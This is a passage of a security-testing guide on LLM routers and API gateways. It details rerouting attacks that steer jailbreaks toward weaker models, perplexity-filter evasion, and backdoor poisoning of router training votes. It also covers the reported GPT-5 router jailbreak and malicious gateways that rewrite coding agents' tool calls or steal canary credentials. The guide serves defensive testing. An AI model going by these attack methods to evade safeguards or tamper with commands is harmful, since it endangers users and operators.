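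The researchers had to drop a fourth service, Martian, because it seemed to ignore the customer's list of models and gave identical responses whatever the list contained. A tester should probably check first that a router follows its settings, since there is little point in attacking one that doesn't.

### A filter that worked until the attacker knew about it

Nonsense strings look easy to catch because they have high perplexity, which means that a language model predicts them poorly. For the router that compares past queries, Shafran and colleagues found that a perplexity limit caught 97% of the altered queries and wrongly flagged 3% of normal ones.

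They then changed the search to also keep the string's perplexity close to that of ordinary queries. In their example, the same limit caught none of the altered queries. The new strings were sometimes less effective. Against the BERT router on MMLU, the share of queries moved fell from 100% to 66%, but it fell much less in most other combinations of router and benchmark.

Asking a language model to spot or rewrite odd queries costs money on every query, which defeats the router's purpose of saving money. Watching for users who reach the strong model unusually often is cheaper, but it can flag users who simply have hard questions, and an attacker can evade it by opening new accounts.

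### Poisoned ratings

RouteLLM's routers learn from ratings of model answers, many of them from Chatbot Arena, a public site where anyone can vote on which of two answers is better. In *Life-Cycle Routing Vulnerabilities of LLM Router*, Lin, Ji and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who votes dishonestly. They added a meaningless phrase to 10% of the simple training queries, labelled those queries as needing the strong model, and trained three routers on the altered data.

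Afterwards, the phrase sent 97.9% of test queries to the strong model on the Llama-based router and 85.9% on the matrix factorization router. Accuracy on ordinary queries fell by 4.8% on the first router and 0.2% on the second, so a normal accuracy test would miss the backdoor in the matrix factorization router. The phrase had no effect on the router that compares past queries, which has no trained parameters to corrupt, and a longer phrase moved only 1.3% of the queries.

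The attack needs a lot of influence over the data. Lin and colleagues edited the training set directly, whereas a real attacker would have to get many dishonest votes past the site's operators. A company that rents its router can't inspect the training data, but it can ask the vendor where the ratings came from.

Lin and colleagues conclude that routers without training are the most robust, both to poisoning and to attacks on finished routers. The wider claim is doubtful. Their attack using readable sentence openings typical of hard queries moved 30% of simple questions on the comparison router and 69% on the Llama-based one. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RerouteGuard*, ran a version of this attack on school mathematics problems and found the opposite order, with 79% moved on the comparison router and 41% on the Llama-based one. A company shouldn't assume that a type of router is safe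 because it did well on someone else's queries.

### Three harms, three tests

Rerouting can raise costs, produce worse answers, or send a harmful request to a model with weaker safeguards. Zhang and colleagues measured these harms separately on the four RouteLLM routers, with GPT-4o as the strong model and Mixtral 8x7B as the weak one. The table shows the share of queries that switched models when the attacker could see the router's scores.

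| Router | To the strong model (mathematics) | To the weak model (mathematics) | To the weak model (harmful requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with past queries | 90% | 71% | 45% |
| Matrix factorization | 99% | 95% | 92% |
| BERT classifier | 99% | 74% | 23% |
| Llama-based | 86% | 10% | 9% |

The four routers would look similar in a test of cost alone, but the matrix factorization router is far worse than the others on harmful requests, and the Llama-based router mostly resists attempts to push queries down to the weaker model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that any added text tends to make a query look more complex, which makes it easier for an attacker to raise scores than to lower them. Some attempts to push queries down sent more of them to the strong model instead.

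Against the matrix factorization router, the attack cut the system's mathematics score from 38% to 15%, close to the 14% that the weak model scores alone.

Even without an attack, routing made the system about four times as likely to give a harmful answer as the strong model, GPT-4o, was on its own. The test set had 250 harmful prompts, made up of 50 plain requests and four jailbreak versions of each. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 10.4% of them and Mixtral to 76%. If each model gets half of the prompts, the expected rate is 0.5 × 10.4% + 0.5 × 76% ≈ 43%, and the four routers' rates were between 40% and 45%. The attack on the matrix factorization router raised its rate from 43% to 73%.

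Routers are supposed to recognize difficult requests, but a dangerous request may be short and plainly worded, so it can look easy. In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025), most of the harmful requests in AdvBench went to the weak model even when nobody attacked the router. That model, Mistral-7B, complied with all of them, while GPT-4o complied with none of the plain requests. A company's router could therefore have perfect control plane integrity and still send the most dangerous requests to the model least likely to refuse them.

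### What RerouteGuard catches

Zhang and colleagues propose a detector that screens queries before they reach the router. They trained it on pairs of queries, some of the same kind (both normal or both altered) and some mixed, so that it learned to tell normal queries from altered ones. When a new query arrives, the detector compares it with several normal queries and blocks it if most of the comparisons find a mismatch.

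They give its detection rate for altered queries as over 99% or 100%, and its average false alarm rate as below 2.5% or below 4%, depending on the passage. If a service gets 10,000 queries a day and 20 of them are attacks, even a 2.5% false alarm rate would block about 250 legitimate queries, so only about 7% of the blocked queries would be attacks.

The detection rates apply to attacks that already existed, and the perplexity filter also seemed effective until someone designed an attack to evade it. The detector's training examples all had the added text at the start of the query. In Tang, Yan and colleagues' *Route to Rome Attack*, the text goes at the end, and the attacker prepares it on a group of substitute routers. A tester should try both positions and include an attacker who knows about the detector.

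It also doesn't address the baseline problem, because a plain harmful request contains no added text to detect.

How to handle a flagged query depends on the harm. Shafran and colleagues mention sending all flagged queries to the weak model, which makes sense against an attacker trying to run up the bill. But it would help an attacker looking for weaker safeguards. Blocking flagged queries avoids this but inconveniences legitimate users whose queries are wrongly flagged.

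### The reports about GPT-5's router

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. The company described it as an efficient model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a real-time router that directs conversations between them, according to Security Boulevard's *It Took a Day for SPLX, NeuralTrust to Jailbreak OpenAI’s GPT-5* (2025). *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the router was unpopular from the start.

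Twelve days after GPT-5 launched, the security company Adversa AI published *PROMISQROUTE*, which claims that adding a few ordinary words to a harmful request could send it to a weaker model. The company's researchers sent GPT-5 an old jailbreak, and it refused. When they put a request for a quick, casual conversation before the jailbreak, GPT-5 complied almost at once. They also tried selecting the reasoning model by hand, and it reasoned for nearly a minute and refused.

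The speed fits their explanation, but they couldn't see which model had answered, as they admit for an earlier trial. They describe individual exchanges and give no success rates. The same model may refuse a request once and accept it the next time, and asking it to keep things light could make it less careful. To separate these explanations, a tester would send the jailbreak directly to each model, with and without the added words, and repeat each of the four combinations many times. OpenAI could settle the question from its routing logs.

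If the claim is right, the router may have been working properly, since a user who asks for a quick answer might well want the faster model. The fault would be the faster model's weaker safeguards.

Adversa AI also estimates that routing saves OpenAI about $1.86 billion a year, but warns readers not to take its estimates as ground truth. SecurityWeek and Zhang and colleagues both repeated the figure without adding evidence for it. Zhang and colleagues also present the episode as a hijacking by malicious attackers.

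### Routing for safety, and falling back

A router can also send sensitive queries to a more careful model. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, September 2025) claimed that OpenAI was diverting some GPT-5 prompts to an undocumented safety variant. This is weak evidence about OpenAI's system, because Lex is pseudonymous and used a language model to analyse the data.

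The design is reasonable, but it needs to be tested for both kinds of error. The tester sends harmful requests and counts how many the router fails to divert, then sends harmless requests on the same topics and counts how many it diverts. For a coding assistant, the harmless requests might include questions about fixing a security flaw, which use much of the same vocabulary as questions about exploiting one.

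Many systems also fall back to another model when their first choice is overloaded or too slow. This fallback doesn't depend on the score, so a tester who only varies the prompts may never see it. The tester can check for it by making the strong model unavailable on a test system and running the harmful requests again. Systems that fall back after a refusal are particularly risky, because the second model may answer a request that the first one refused.

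### How Claude requests reached the wrong servers

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a routing failure that no attacker caused. From 5 August 2025, some requests to its Claude Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for an upcoming version of the service that could read much longer inputs. The requests reached the right model, but the server configuration was wrong for them and the answers got worse.

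At first, this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to Anthropic's load balancing sent more short requests to the long-input servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's coding assistant, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. The share was much lower for customers who reached the model through other companies, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

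Misrouting a small share of requests can affect many people. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a developer who sent 45 requests would have about a 30% chance of being affected at least once (1 − 0.992⁴⁵ ≈ 0.30). The chances weren't actually independent, because the routing was "sticky". Once a request had gone to the wrong server, its follow-ups probably went there too, so some users were affected much more than the averages suggest.

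Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks by engineers and an initial release to a small group. These checks missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company also blames its reliance on noisy evaluations. Two other bugs overlapped with this one and produced different symptoms on different platforms, which made the complaints look random. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the load-balancing change.

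A benchmark could easily have missed this fault. If a 500-question test runs on the live service and 0.8% of its requests are misrouted, four questions are affected. Even if the model gets all four wrong, its score falls by at most 0.8 percentage points. For a model that scores 80%, the standard error is about 1.8 points, so the drop would be too small to distinguish from noise. Counting the short requests that arrived at long-input servers would probably have exposed the fault much sooner.

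Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and finished rolling it out on 18 September. It promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous quality checks on its live systems.

### Running the test

The tester starts by listing every model the router can reach, including fallbacks, and writing down the policy the router is supposed to follow. For each query, the log should record the score, the threshold, the chosen model and version, the group of servers, the cost, and the reason for the choice. The servers should be logged because, in Anthropic's case, the model's name alone would have looked correct. If the company rents its router, the log may contain only the model that the vendor reports, and an outside intermediary could report one model and use another.

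Next, the tester pairs each query with harmless variants, which might reword it, add a polite opening, fix a typing error or attach an irrelevant file. The meaning stays the same, so the router should mostly choose the same model. Some queries will switch models because they are close to the threshold or because the router is partly random, so the tester also resends the original query unchanged. If 2 queries in 200 switch models when resent unchanged and 30 switch after a polite opening is added, the opening caused most of the 30 switches.

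Testers run the variants before attempting any deliberate attack, because the variants take little effort and show what happens to ordinary users. Each harm then needs its own queries and measurement.

| Harm | What to send | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Inflated cost | Easy queries, with and without added text | Share moved to the strong model, and the change in the bill |
| Poorer answers | Hard queries with known answers, with and without added text | Share moved to the weak model, and the drop in correct answers |
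| Weaker safeguards | Harmful requests, through the router and directly to every model | Where the requests go, and how often each model complies |

For the last harm, the tester can combine the results as H = Σ w_m · h_m, where w_m is the share of harmful requests that reach model m, h_m is the share of those that model m answers harmfully, and H is the share of all harmful requests that get a harmful answer. The weights have to be measured on harmful requests, because a router that sends 20% of ordinary requests to the weak model may send it most of the harmful ones.

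Suppose the strong model answers 1% of the harmful requests, the weak model 6% and the fallback 20%. If the router sends 30% of the requests to the strong model and 70% to the weak one, and these rates hold for the requests each model receives, H is 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 6% = 4.5%. An attacker who can steer the router gets answers to close to 6% of harmful requests, and anyone who asks while both main models are down gets answers to 20%. The tester should report all three figures, because the two worse cases can't be seen from 4.5% alone.

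Adversa AI recommends never using the prompt to choose a route, which would stop the attack but also remove the router's main way of judging difficulty. Its other suggestion, a common safety filter for every model, is more practical, though the filter will also make mistakes. The company that runs the router could also remove any model that fails the safety test from the router's list. It would lose some of the savings, but an attacker would gain much less by steering the router.

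For the company's assistant, which only its own developers use, the cost and quality tests matter more than the safety test. A downloaded file becomes part of the prompt, so its contents could make the router send routine work to the expensive model or a difficult bug to the weak one without any developer intending it.

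## Testing whether a gateway steals or alters traffic

The company's two highest-ranked assumptions both depend on its rented gateway. One is that the command that runs is the one the model wrote, and the other is that nobody uses the secrets that pass through the gateway. In 2026, researchers tested both assumptions on gateways that anyone could sign up for, and some of the gateways failed.

### What encryption leaves open

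The gateway can read and change everything that passes between its two encrypted connections, so strengthening either connection wouldn't prevent tampering. Certificate pinning, for example, makes a client accept only one known certificate. This stops anyone else from posing as the gateway, but it can't show that a returned tool call came from the model, which would require a signature from the provider.

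A request may also pass through more than one gateway. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026), a detailed summary of *Your Agent Is Mine*, repeats its example of a developer who buys access from a reseller on Taobao, a Chinese marketplace. The reseller gets its keys from an aggregator, which sends requests through OpenRouter, which passes them to the model's host. The developer's settings contain only the reseller's address. If three gateways in a chain each had an independent 2% chance of being malicious, the chance that at least one was malicious would be about 6% (1 − 0.98³ ≈ 0.06).

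### Nine gateways out of 428

For *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu and colleagues bought access to 28 paid gateways from online shops and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They opened an account with each gateway and connected a coding agent running in a sandbox. The agent's tasks involved shell commands, package installations and file changes, and it executed every tool call the gateway returned. The sandbox recorded network connections, changed files and new processes. A second agent sorted the suspicious runs into harmless rewriting, possible attacks and confirmed attacks.

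A gateway counted as injecting code only if it rewrote a tool call into an attacker-controlled command or package. The traffic also contained canaries, including Amazon Web Services (AWS) credentials and the private key to an Ethereum wallet with a small balance. An AWS credential counted as touched only if somebody later used it.

| Behaviour | Paid gateways (28) | Free gateways (400) |
|---|---|---|
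| Injected malicious code | 1 | 8 |
| Injected it only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Used an AWS canary | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied the Ethereum wallet | 0 | 1 |

The wallet held less than $50. Fu and colleagues cite the same study but count 18 gateways that abused credentials. They don't explain the number, but they probably added the gateway that emptied the wallet to the 17 that used AWS canaries. That sum is correct only if the 17 don't already include that gateway.

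The table doesn't show that paying for access makes it safer. No paid gateway used an AWS canary, but if paid gateways did so at the free gateways' rate of 4.25%, a sample of 28 would include none that did about 30% of the time. One injecting gateway out of 28 is compatible with a true rate from 0.1% to 18%.

The sample also covers only part of the market. According to Crosley, most of the gateways came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and two open-source templates dominated the free ones. Liu and colleagues did not test gateways that large companies run for themselves. The tester therefore can't use "nine in 428" as the chance that the company's vendor is malicious.

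Two of the free gateways hid their attacks. One did not attack during the first 50 requests. The other altered commands only when the agent seemed to be approving them automatically and the project was written in Rust or Go. A tester who sent only ten requests would have passed both. Other gateways may have had triggers that the study never set off, so the nine it found are a minimum.

### How honest gateways end up exposing their customers

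An honest gateway operator can still send customers' requests through someone else's insecure system. Liu and colleagues ran two experiments to see how this might happen.

The researchers first leaked one of their own OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups where gateway operators gather. Strangers used it to process 100 million tokens, and the traffic exposed more than seven Codex sessions. Crosley notes that the provider's logs couldn't always show who had reused the key, which could have been a gateway operator, someone further along a chain of resellers, or an unrelated person.

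For the second experiment, the researchers set up deliberately insecure gateways on 20 web domains and 20 internet addresses. The gateways received more than 40,000 unauthorized access attempts from 147 addresses, and many of these attempts were probably automated scans. Later, other people's services began sending real customers' traffic through the gateways, about two billion tokens. This traffic included 440 Codex sessions from 398 projects or machines and exposed 99 credentials.

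In 401 of the 440 sessions, the agent ran commands without asking the user. An attacker in the researchers' position could have altered those commands without a trigger or any other disguise. The users could not have known that their sessions had reached a research project. Liu and colleagues kept only totals and salted hashes, which are scrambled values that are hard to turn back into the original text.

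### What coding agents do with an altered reply

An altered command causes harm only if the agent accepts and executes it. Liu and colleagues tested acceptance with their own gateway, which could carry out each type of attack. They sent 1,000 requests per attack through each of four agent programs, including Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The altered tool calls arrived in a valid format every time for ordinary injection and 99.6% of the time when the gateway swapped one package for another. None of the four programs checked whether the reply had been altered. A permission prompt or a sandbox could still have stopped the command.

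Fu and colleagues followed the altered replies through to execution in July 2026. They treat a reply r as two parts, the explanation the developer reads and the action the agent takes:

r = ⟨r_txt, r_act⟩

They then altered replies in four increasingly subtle ways. A reply might, for example, say that the agent will run the tests and include the command to do so.

1. **Substitution.** The gateway discards the whole reply and sends only a malicious command. The tests never run, so the developer may notice.
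2. **Appending.** The gateway keeps the explanation and the test command but adds a malicious command after them. The tests run as promised, and the explanation doesn't mention the extra step.
3. **Polishing.** The gateway also rewrites the explanation to give the extra command a plausible purpose, perhaps as a package that the tests need.
4. **Blending.** The gateway uses the model itself to write a new reply that includes the malicious command in the model's usual style.

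Blending is the hardest method for an attacker to use, because the gateway needs the model's probabilities for each next token. It is probably practical mainly with open-weight models or with providers that reveal those probabilities.

The researchers wrote 400 malicious samples and tested them on Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode while the agents worked on realistic programming tasks. Without added protection, all four agents had a defence success rate of 0% at every level. Even the crudest alteration worked, so an attacker who controls a gateway has little need for subtler ones unless someone is reviewing the replies.

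These agents have nothing to compare a reply with, so any agent that trusts its gateway would probably get the same 0%. Fu and colleagues also tried a list of permitted commands and a review by a second language model. Each helped in some settings, but neither stopped the attacks completely.

### Three defences on the developer's machine

A company can check commands before they run, though it can't make its provider sign replies. Liu and colleagues tested two such checks, along with a log, on artificial data. The figures below come from Crosley.

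| Defence | Ordinary injection | Swapped package | Injection under conditions | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gate | 100% blocked | 100% blocked | Not measured | 1.0% |
| Anomaly screening | 89.0% flagged | 50.0% flagged | 50.9% flagged | 6.7% |
| Tamper-evident log | Records only | Records only | Records only | None |

The policy gate blocks downloads from websites not on the company's list and installations of packages not on a second list. It wrongly blocked 10 of 1,000 harmless commands, all downloads from mirror sites missing from the first list.

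The gate needs a package list because a gateway can replace a popular package with a similarly named malicious one on the same trusted site, and a gate that checks only websites would let it through. Liu and colleagues describe the gate inconsistently, as checking only websites in one part of the study and as having a package list in another. The 100% figure for swapped packages comes from the version with the list.

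That perfect score also depends on the attacker not knowing about the gate. In a simple follow-up test, an attacker who knew about it got past it every time, either by hosting the malicious file on a permitted site or by planting a script for a harmless-looking command to run later. The gate is still worth having because it stops careless attackers and takes little effort to set up, but the company shouldn't treat it as proof that commands are genuine.

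Anomaly screening scores each command on signs of risk, such as unusual shell syntax or random-looking text. At the rate in the table, a coding agent that made 300 harmless tool calls in a session would trigger about 20 false alarms, and developers would soon start ignoring them. Settings that cut the false alarm rate to 1% caught only 43.5% of ordinary injections and almost no swapped packages.

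After an incident, the company can use the log to find out which sessions passed through a bad gateway and which secrets they contained, but the log doesn't prevent attacks. Each entry takes about 1.26 kilobytes, so a million take up roughly 1.3 gigabytes. The company needs to remove secrets before saving the entries and to store the log where the gateway's operator can't reach it.

A gate can also fail without anyone noticing. In Claude Code, a company can build one as a hook, a small program that runs before each tool call. Crosley warns that the command still runs if the hook crashes or takes too long, and that a mistyped path in the settings silently disables the hook. A tester should therefore submit a harmless command that the gate is supposed to block, then make the hook crash and submit the command again. If the command is blocked the first time but runs the second, the gate stops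 working when the hook crashes.

### Two million decoy prompts

None of these defences prevents a gateway from copying secrets. Exposing this copying requires a decoy, as it did with Tor's exit relays. Dragos, an industrial security company, used decoys on a much larger scale between July and November 2026.

HD Moore, its chief research officer, sent nearly two million prompts to AI services. Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap* reports that each contained a web link, a fake login and a working AWS key to an empty account, none of which existed anywhere else. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, which summarizes an Ars Technica article, adds that Moore sent each secret in only one request to one provider. Any later use of a secret therefore identified the prompt it came from.

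Knowing the prompt doesn't reveal which company leaked it, because several may have handled the request. Moore therefore sent identical requests to the same model through different resellers and watched which secrets people used. If an attacker uses a secret sent through one reseller and no one uses those sent through the others, that reseller becomes the main suspect.

His team also mapped about 2,000 routes by examining nested error messages and seeing which machines fetched images. Hundreds of these routes included a system the team couldn't identify.

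The most serious result was evidence that attackers had broken into at least three companies that host AI models. In the worst case, they stole about 200 AWS keys in the second half of October. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that the attackers tested some of the keys within hours. They then made tens of thousands of requests to AWS, searched for stored files and passwords, tried to switch on AI models, and created their own user accounts so that they could return.

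According to UA.News, some of the prompts stolen in one of the leaks came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Moore inferred from this that someone was copying the data at the point where requests entered the provider's system.

A second group of leaks came from resellers in an online marketplace for AI services. The resellers could read and keep customers' prompts with ordinary logging tools, without breaking into anything. People who obtained those prompts later used the test credentials.

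Systems at a Chinese AI laboratory opened the secret links in more than half of the requests sent to its models from July to October. Many providers offer Zero Data Retention, a promise not to store prompts or replies. Among requests marked for zero retention or no data collection, the share was about two thirds, so these settings gave no visible protection. Requests sent through some US hosting companies that resold the laboratory's models had the same result.

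An opened link is weaker evidence than a stolen key, because software may open links automatically while processing a prompt, without anyone keeping a copy. A link opened days later is stronger evidence than one opened immediately, because a system that has stored nothing shouldn't open it that late. *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* describes a link that someone in China first opened 24 days after Moore sent it, and that several other devices opened later. One of the planted links ended up in a company's internal chat.

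The experiment shows that some routes leaked, but not that most did. It tested only for reading and reuse, so a gateway that rewrites commands could still pass Moore's test.

### OpenRouter's response

OpenRouter said the leaks had not involved its own systems. It removed three providers, notified customers who might have been affected, and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints until they passed a check. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* adds that some of the 125 lost the label only as a precaution. OpenRouter also adopted Dragos's canary method to check where its providers send requests.

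Press accounts disagree about whether anyone named the three providers. Network Security Magazine writes that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos named them. It mentions that Together AI, Phala and Novita had published disclosures, but doesn't connect them to the removals. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* identifies those three companies as the ones OpenRouter removed, and lists OpenRouter's official statement among its sources. That makes its version more likely, but a careful tester would treat the identification as unconfirmed.

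ENTER.CO also summarizes what the three companies disclosed:

- **Together AI** said that an AI coding agent had exposed a credential on GitHub, a site for sharing code. An outsider used it to download stored samples of prompts from June and July.
- **Phala** said that an attacker had broken into a server handling requests from OpenRouter on 21 and 22 October, and possibly until 8 November.
- **Novita** said that a routing mistake had sent some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax's own service between 28 May and 11 November.

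Novita's mistake was a failure of fidelity, since the requests went to a company the customer hadn't chosen. It lasted more than five months, apparently without an attacker. In the other two cases, the requests reached the right company, which then failed to protect them.

Vetting the gateway's vendor is therefore not enough for the company with the coding assistant, because a gateway that can choose among dozens of hosts sends the company's source code to whichever one it selects. The company can reduce this risk by choosing the hosts itself instead of accepting the gateway's default pool.

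### When the company runs the gateway itself

If the company ran its own gateway, it would no longer depend on a vendor, but it would have to protect a valuable target, because a gateway stores the keys to every provider account it uses. Xie and colleagues explain that the gateway gives each customer a separate credential and attaches the real provider key only when it forwards a request, so an intruder could steal all the provider keys at once.

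In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway, on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public library of Python software. According to Fu and colleagues, these versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, collected credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* (2026) notes that the malicious code could also read every request and response that an affected gateway handled.

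Help Net Security and Liu et al. attribute the LiteLLM attack to dependency confusion, in which an attacker tricks an installer into fetching a public package instead of a private one with the same name. Crosley instead traces it to a stolen PyPI publishing token, which the attackers obtained by first compromising Trivy, a security scanner. The stolen token fits the facts better because the malicious versions appeared under LiteLLM's own name on PyPI, where publishing normally requires the project's credentials, whereas dependency confusion relies on a package from a different source.

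Attackers can also exploit flaws in genuine versions. On 1 October 2026, a public database of Python vulnerabilities added eleven entries for LiteLLM, most of which other databases had listed since June. One flaw let any logged-in user redirect a request to a server of their choice, along with the gateway's provider keys. LiteLLM had tried to prevent this with a list of forbidden settings, but the list was incomplete and the gateway didn't check settings nested inside other fields. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, which grants only what a rule explicitly permits, LiteLLM would have used a list of allowed settings instead.

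Another flaw was worse in that an attacker didn't need an account. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes how attackers could combine it with a flaw in a web framework to run any code on the gateway. Outside researchers have linked the Qilin ransomware group to real attacks of this kind.

The company could have received the malicious code in March if it had installed every new version immediately, but waiting months before each update would have left it with the key-stealing flaw long after LiteLLM released a fix on 9 August. A reasonable compromise is to wait a few days before routine updates, install security fixes as soon as someone has checked them, and use provider keys with low spending limits in the gateway.

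### Checking returned commands

To test the first assumption, the tester asks the assistant to run fixed, harmless commands and compares the commands that arrive with the ones requested. Real attacks target downloads and installations, so the commands should include downloading a file from the tester's own server and installing a harmless package that the tester published. Everything should run on a disposable machine. Models sometimes reword commands on their own, so the tester also sends the same requests directly to the provider to see how often this happens.

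A gateway may attack only under certain conditions, so a test needs to vary the conditions as well as the commands. Crosley lists five kinds of trigger from the study: the tool in use, words in the content, signs of who the user is, the time, and the number of requests. A tester could try automatic and manual approval, five programming languages and three times of day, which makes 30 combinations. Sending 60 requests from a separate account for each combination takes 1,800 requests in total, and is enough to expose a gateway that attacks an account only after 50 requests. The test would miss a gateway that attacks only a particular customer.

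Real traffic provides a better check where the company can use it. Some gateways let a customer supply its own provider account. If the provider also keeps a record of its replies, the tester can compare that record with the log on the developers' machines. Any unexplained difference in a command is evidence of tampering. Keeping the record means giving up zero retention for those requests.

### Planting canaries

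Testing the second assumption takes longer but needs less equipment.

**Each canary secret should appear in one test session and nowhere else.** The tester should record the session's time, model and route. A gateway that switches hosts during a session could send the same secret to several companies, because each query repeats the conversation so far. Short sessions with a fixed host avoid this. The tester should also confirm that no filter removes the secret before it leaves the laptop.

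**Control routes help locate a leak.** One batch of canaries goes through the gateway, a second goes directly to the provider, and a third stays in the same test files and never leaves the machine. If somebody uses a canary from the third batch, the leak is at the company itself.

Suppose the first two batches contain 100 canaries each, and four from the gateway's batch are later used but none from the direct one. This suggests a leak on the gateway's route but doesn't prove it. If the provider were the source and canaries in both batches were equally likely to leak, all four would come from the gateway's batch about 6% of the time. If eight canaries were used, the chance that all came from that batch would be about 0.3%. Even then, the leak could be anywhere on the gateway's route, including any host or reseller behind it, so the tester has to vary the hosts to find out which one is responsible.

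Thieves tried some of Moore's keys within hours, but people opened other planted links weeks or months later. A canary that expires after a week would miss this later activity, so the tester should leave the canaries active for at least several months and report the date of the last check with the results.

**Some tests carry legal risk.** Planting fake secrets in the company's own traffic is unlikely to cause legal trouble, although the gateway's terms may restrict testing. The decoy account should contain nothing of value. If a thief uses a fake secret, the tester can record the attempt but shouldn't try to enter the thief's machine, because many countries would treat that as an offence regardless of what the thief did. Running an open gateway to see who connects, as Liu and colleagues did, is much riskier because it collects strangers' conversations. The company doesn't need to do that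 to test its own vendor, and it should get legal advice before trying.

**A test that detects no theft doesn't show that a gateway is safe.** In Moore's worst case, about 200 keys were stolen across nearly two million prompts, or roughly one per 10,000 prompts. A company that had scattered 100 canaries across the same services would have had about a 1% chance of catching that theft. Concentrating the canaries on the route it actually used would have worked far better, but only if it tested at the right time. Phala's disclosure covers a break-in that may have lasted two days, so a test of that server in September would have found nothing.

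As with Tor's decoys, a thief may wait before using what it stole. *Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems* argues that detection alone can't solve the problem. The company should assume that anyone on the route can read whatever it sends, keep live passwords out of the assistant's reach, and replace any that have already passed through a gateway it no longer trusts.

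## Testing whether the promised model answered

A gateway can cheat its customers by sending their requests to a cheaper model than the one they pay for, even if it never steals a password or alters a command. The company's table lists the assumption that the model on the bill is the model that answered. Testing this assumption requires statistics, because different models can give the same answer to a question and a model's answer can change when the question is repeated.

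### A model name is only a claim

Every response through a gateway includes a model name, but the gateway controls that field and can fill in whatever name the customer expects. The gateway also writes the invoice, so the invoice can't verify which model answered. Asking the model to identify itself doesn't help either, because a hidden instruction can dictate the answer. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) left questions such as "What is your model version?" out of their tests for this reason in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*.

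Substitution can also invalidate a safety score, since the score applies only to the service the testers queried. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared official services with three "shadow APIs", which resell access to well-known models without documenting where they get it. They sent the same jailbreak attempts to both, and an automatic judge scored the replies, with higher scores for more harmful ones.

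On JailbreakBench, one attack on Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 on the official service but only about 0.67 on the shadow APIs, so researchers who tested through a shadow API would understate the official model's risk. An attack on GPT-5 mini, using 50 requests from AdvBench, scored 0.01 officially and 0.05 on one shadow API. This difference is small, but a difference in this direction is more worrying for customers, because the official result makes the shadow API look safer than it is. Zhang and colleagues found 187 academic papers that had used shadow APIs.

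### Twenty services and 25 questions

In October 2026, Wu, Zhao and colleagues tested 20 gateway services that sold GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both (*What the Middleman Delivers*, 2026). They chose 25 questions for each model and asked every service each question five times. They put the same questions to the official service with the same instructions, usually on the same day.

To find questions that distinguish the official model from cheaper ones, Wu and colleagues tried each of 96 candidates three times on the official models and three cheaper models. They kept a question only if the official model answered correctly at least twice and at least two of the cheaper models each failed at least twice.

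One service's results for Claude Opus 5 show how the comparison works. The official service answered 124 of 125 attempts correctly, and the gateway service answered 88. The risk difference is the gap between the two hit rates:

124/125 − 88/125 = 0.992 − 0.704 = 0.288

The gateway service gave 37 wrong answers and the official service gave one. If both were equally accurate, the probability of a split at least this uneven, called the p-value, is about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ by Fisher's exact test.

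A tester who makes many comparisons will get some small p-values by chance. With 36 pairs of a service and a model, a 5% threshold would produce about two false alarms even if every service ran the model it promised. Wu and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the second smallest by half that number, the third smallest by a third of it, and so on. This pair was in a batch of 13, so its corrected value, q, is at most about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

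A pair counted as "confirmed" if q was below 0.05 and the difference was above 0.20. "Suspected" covered smaller differences with q below 0.05, and differences of at least 0.20 with slightly weaker evidence. "Confirmed" refers only to a difference in behaviour, because the test can't identify which model produced it.

The tiny p-value overstates the evidence, because a model that lacks a fact will probably get the question wrong all five times. If the 125 answers were independent, the 95% interval for this gap would be about 21 to 37 percentage points. Wu and colleagues resampled whole questions instead and got an interval of 12.8 to 46.4 points. The gap is almost certainly real, but its size is much less certain than it would be with 125 independent answers.

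When the evidence is weaker, the result can depend on how the tester groups the comparisons. One service's answers for Astra were 5.6 points less accurate than the official ones. The difference had a q of 0.041 when Wu and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons within its batch, but 0.089 when they corrected across all 35 pairs they later retested.

### How much substitution the test can detect

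A gateway could save money by substituting only some of its answers. To measure how much substitution their test would catch, Wu and colleagues mixed real answers from the official models with real answers from three cheaper ones, then applied the same rules to the mixture. The table gives the share of 1,000 simulations that the test flagged with either label.

| Official model | Substitute | 10% replaced | 25% replaced | 50% replaced | All replaced |
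|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | GLM-4.5-Flash | 94.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
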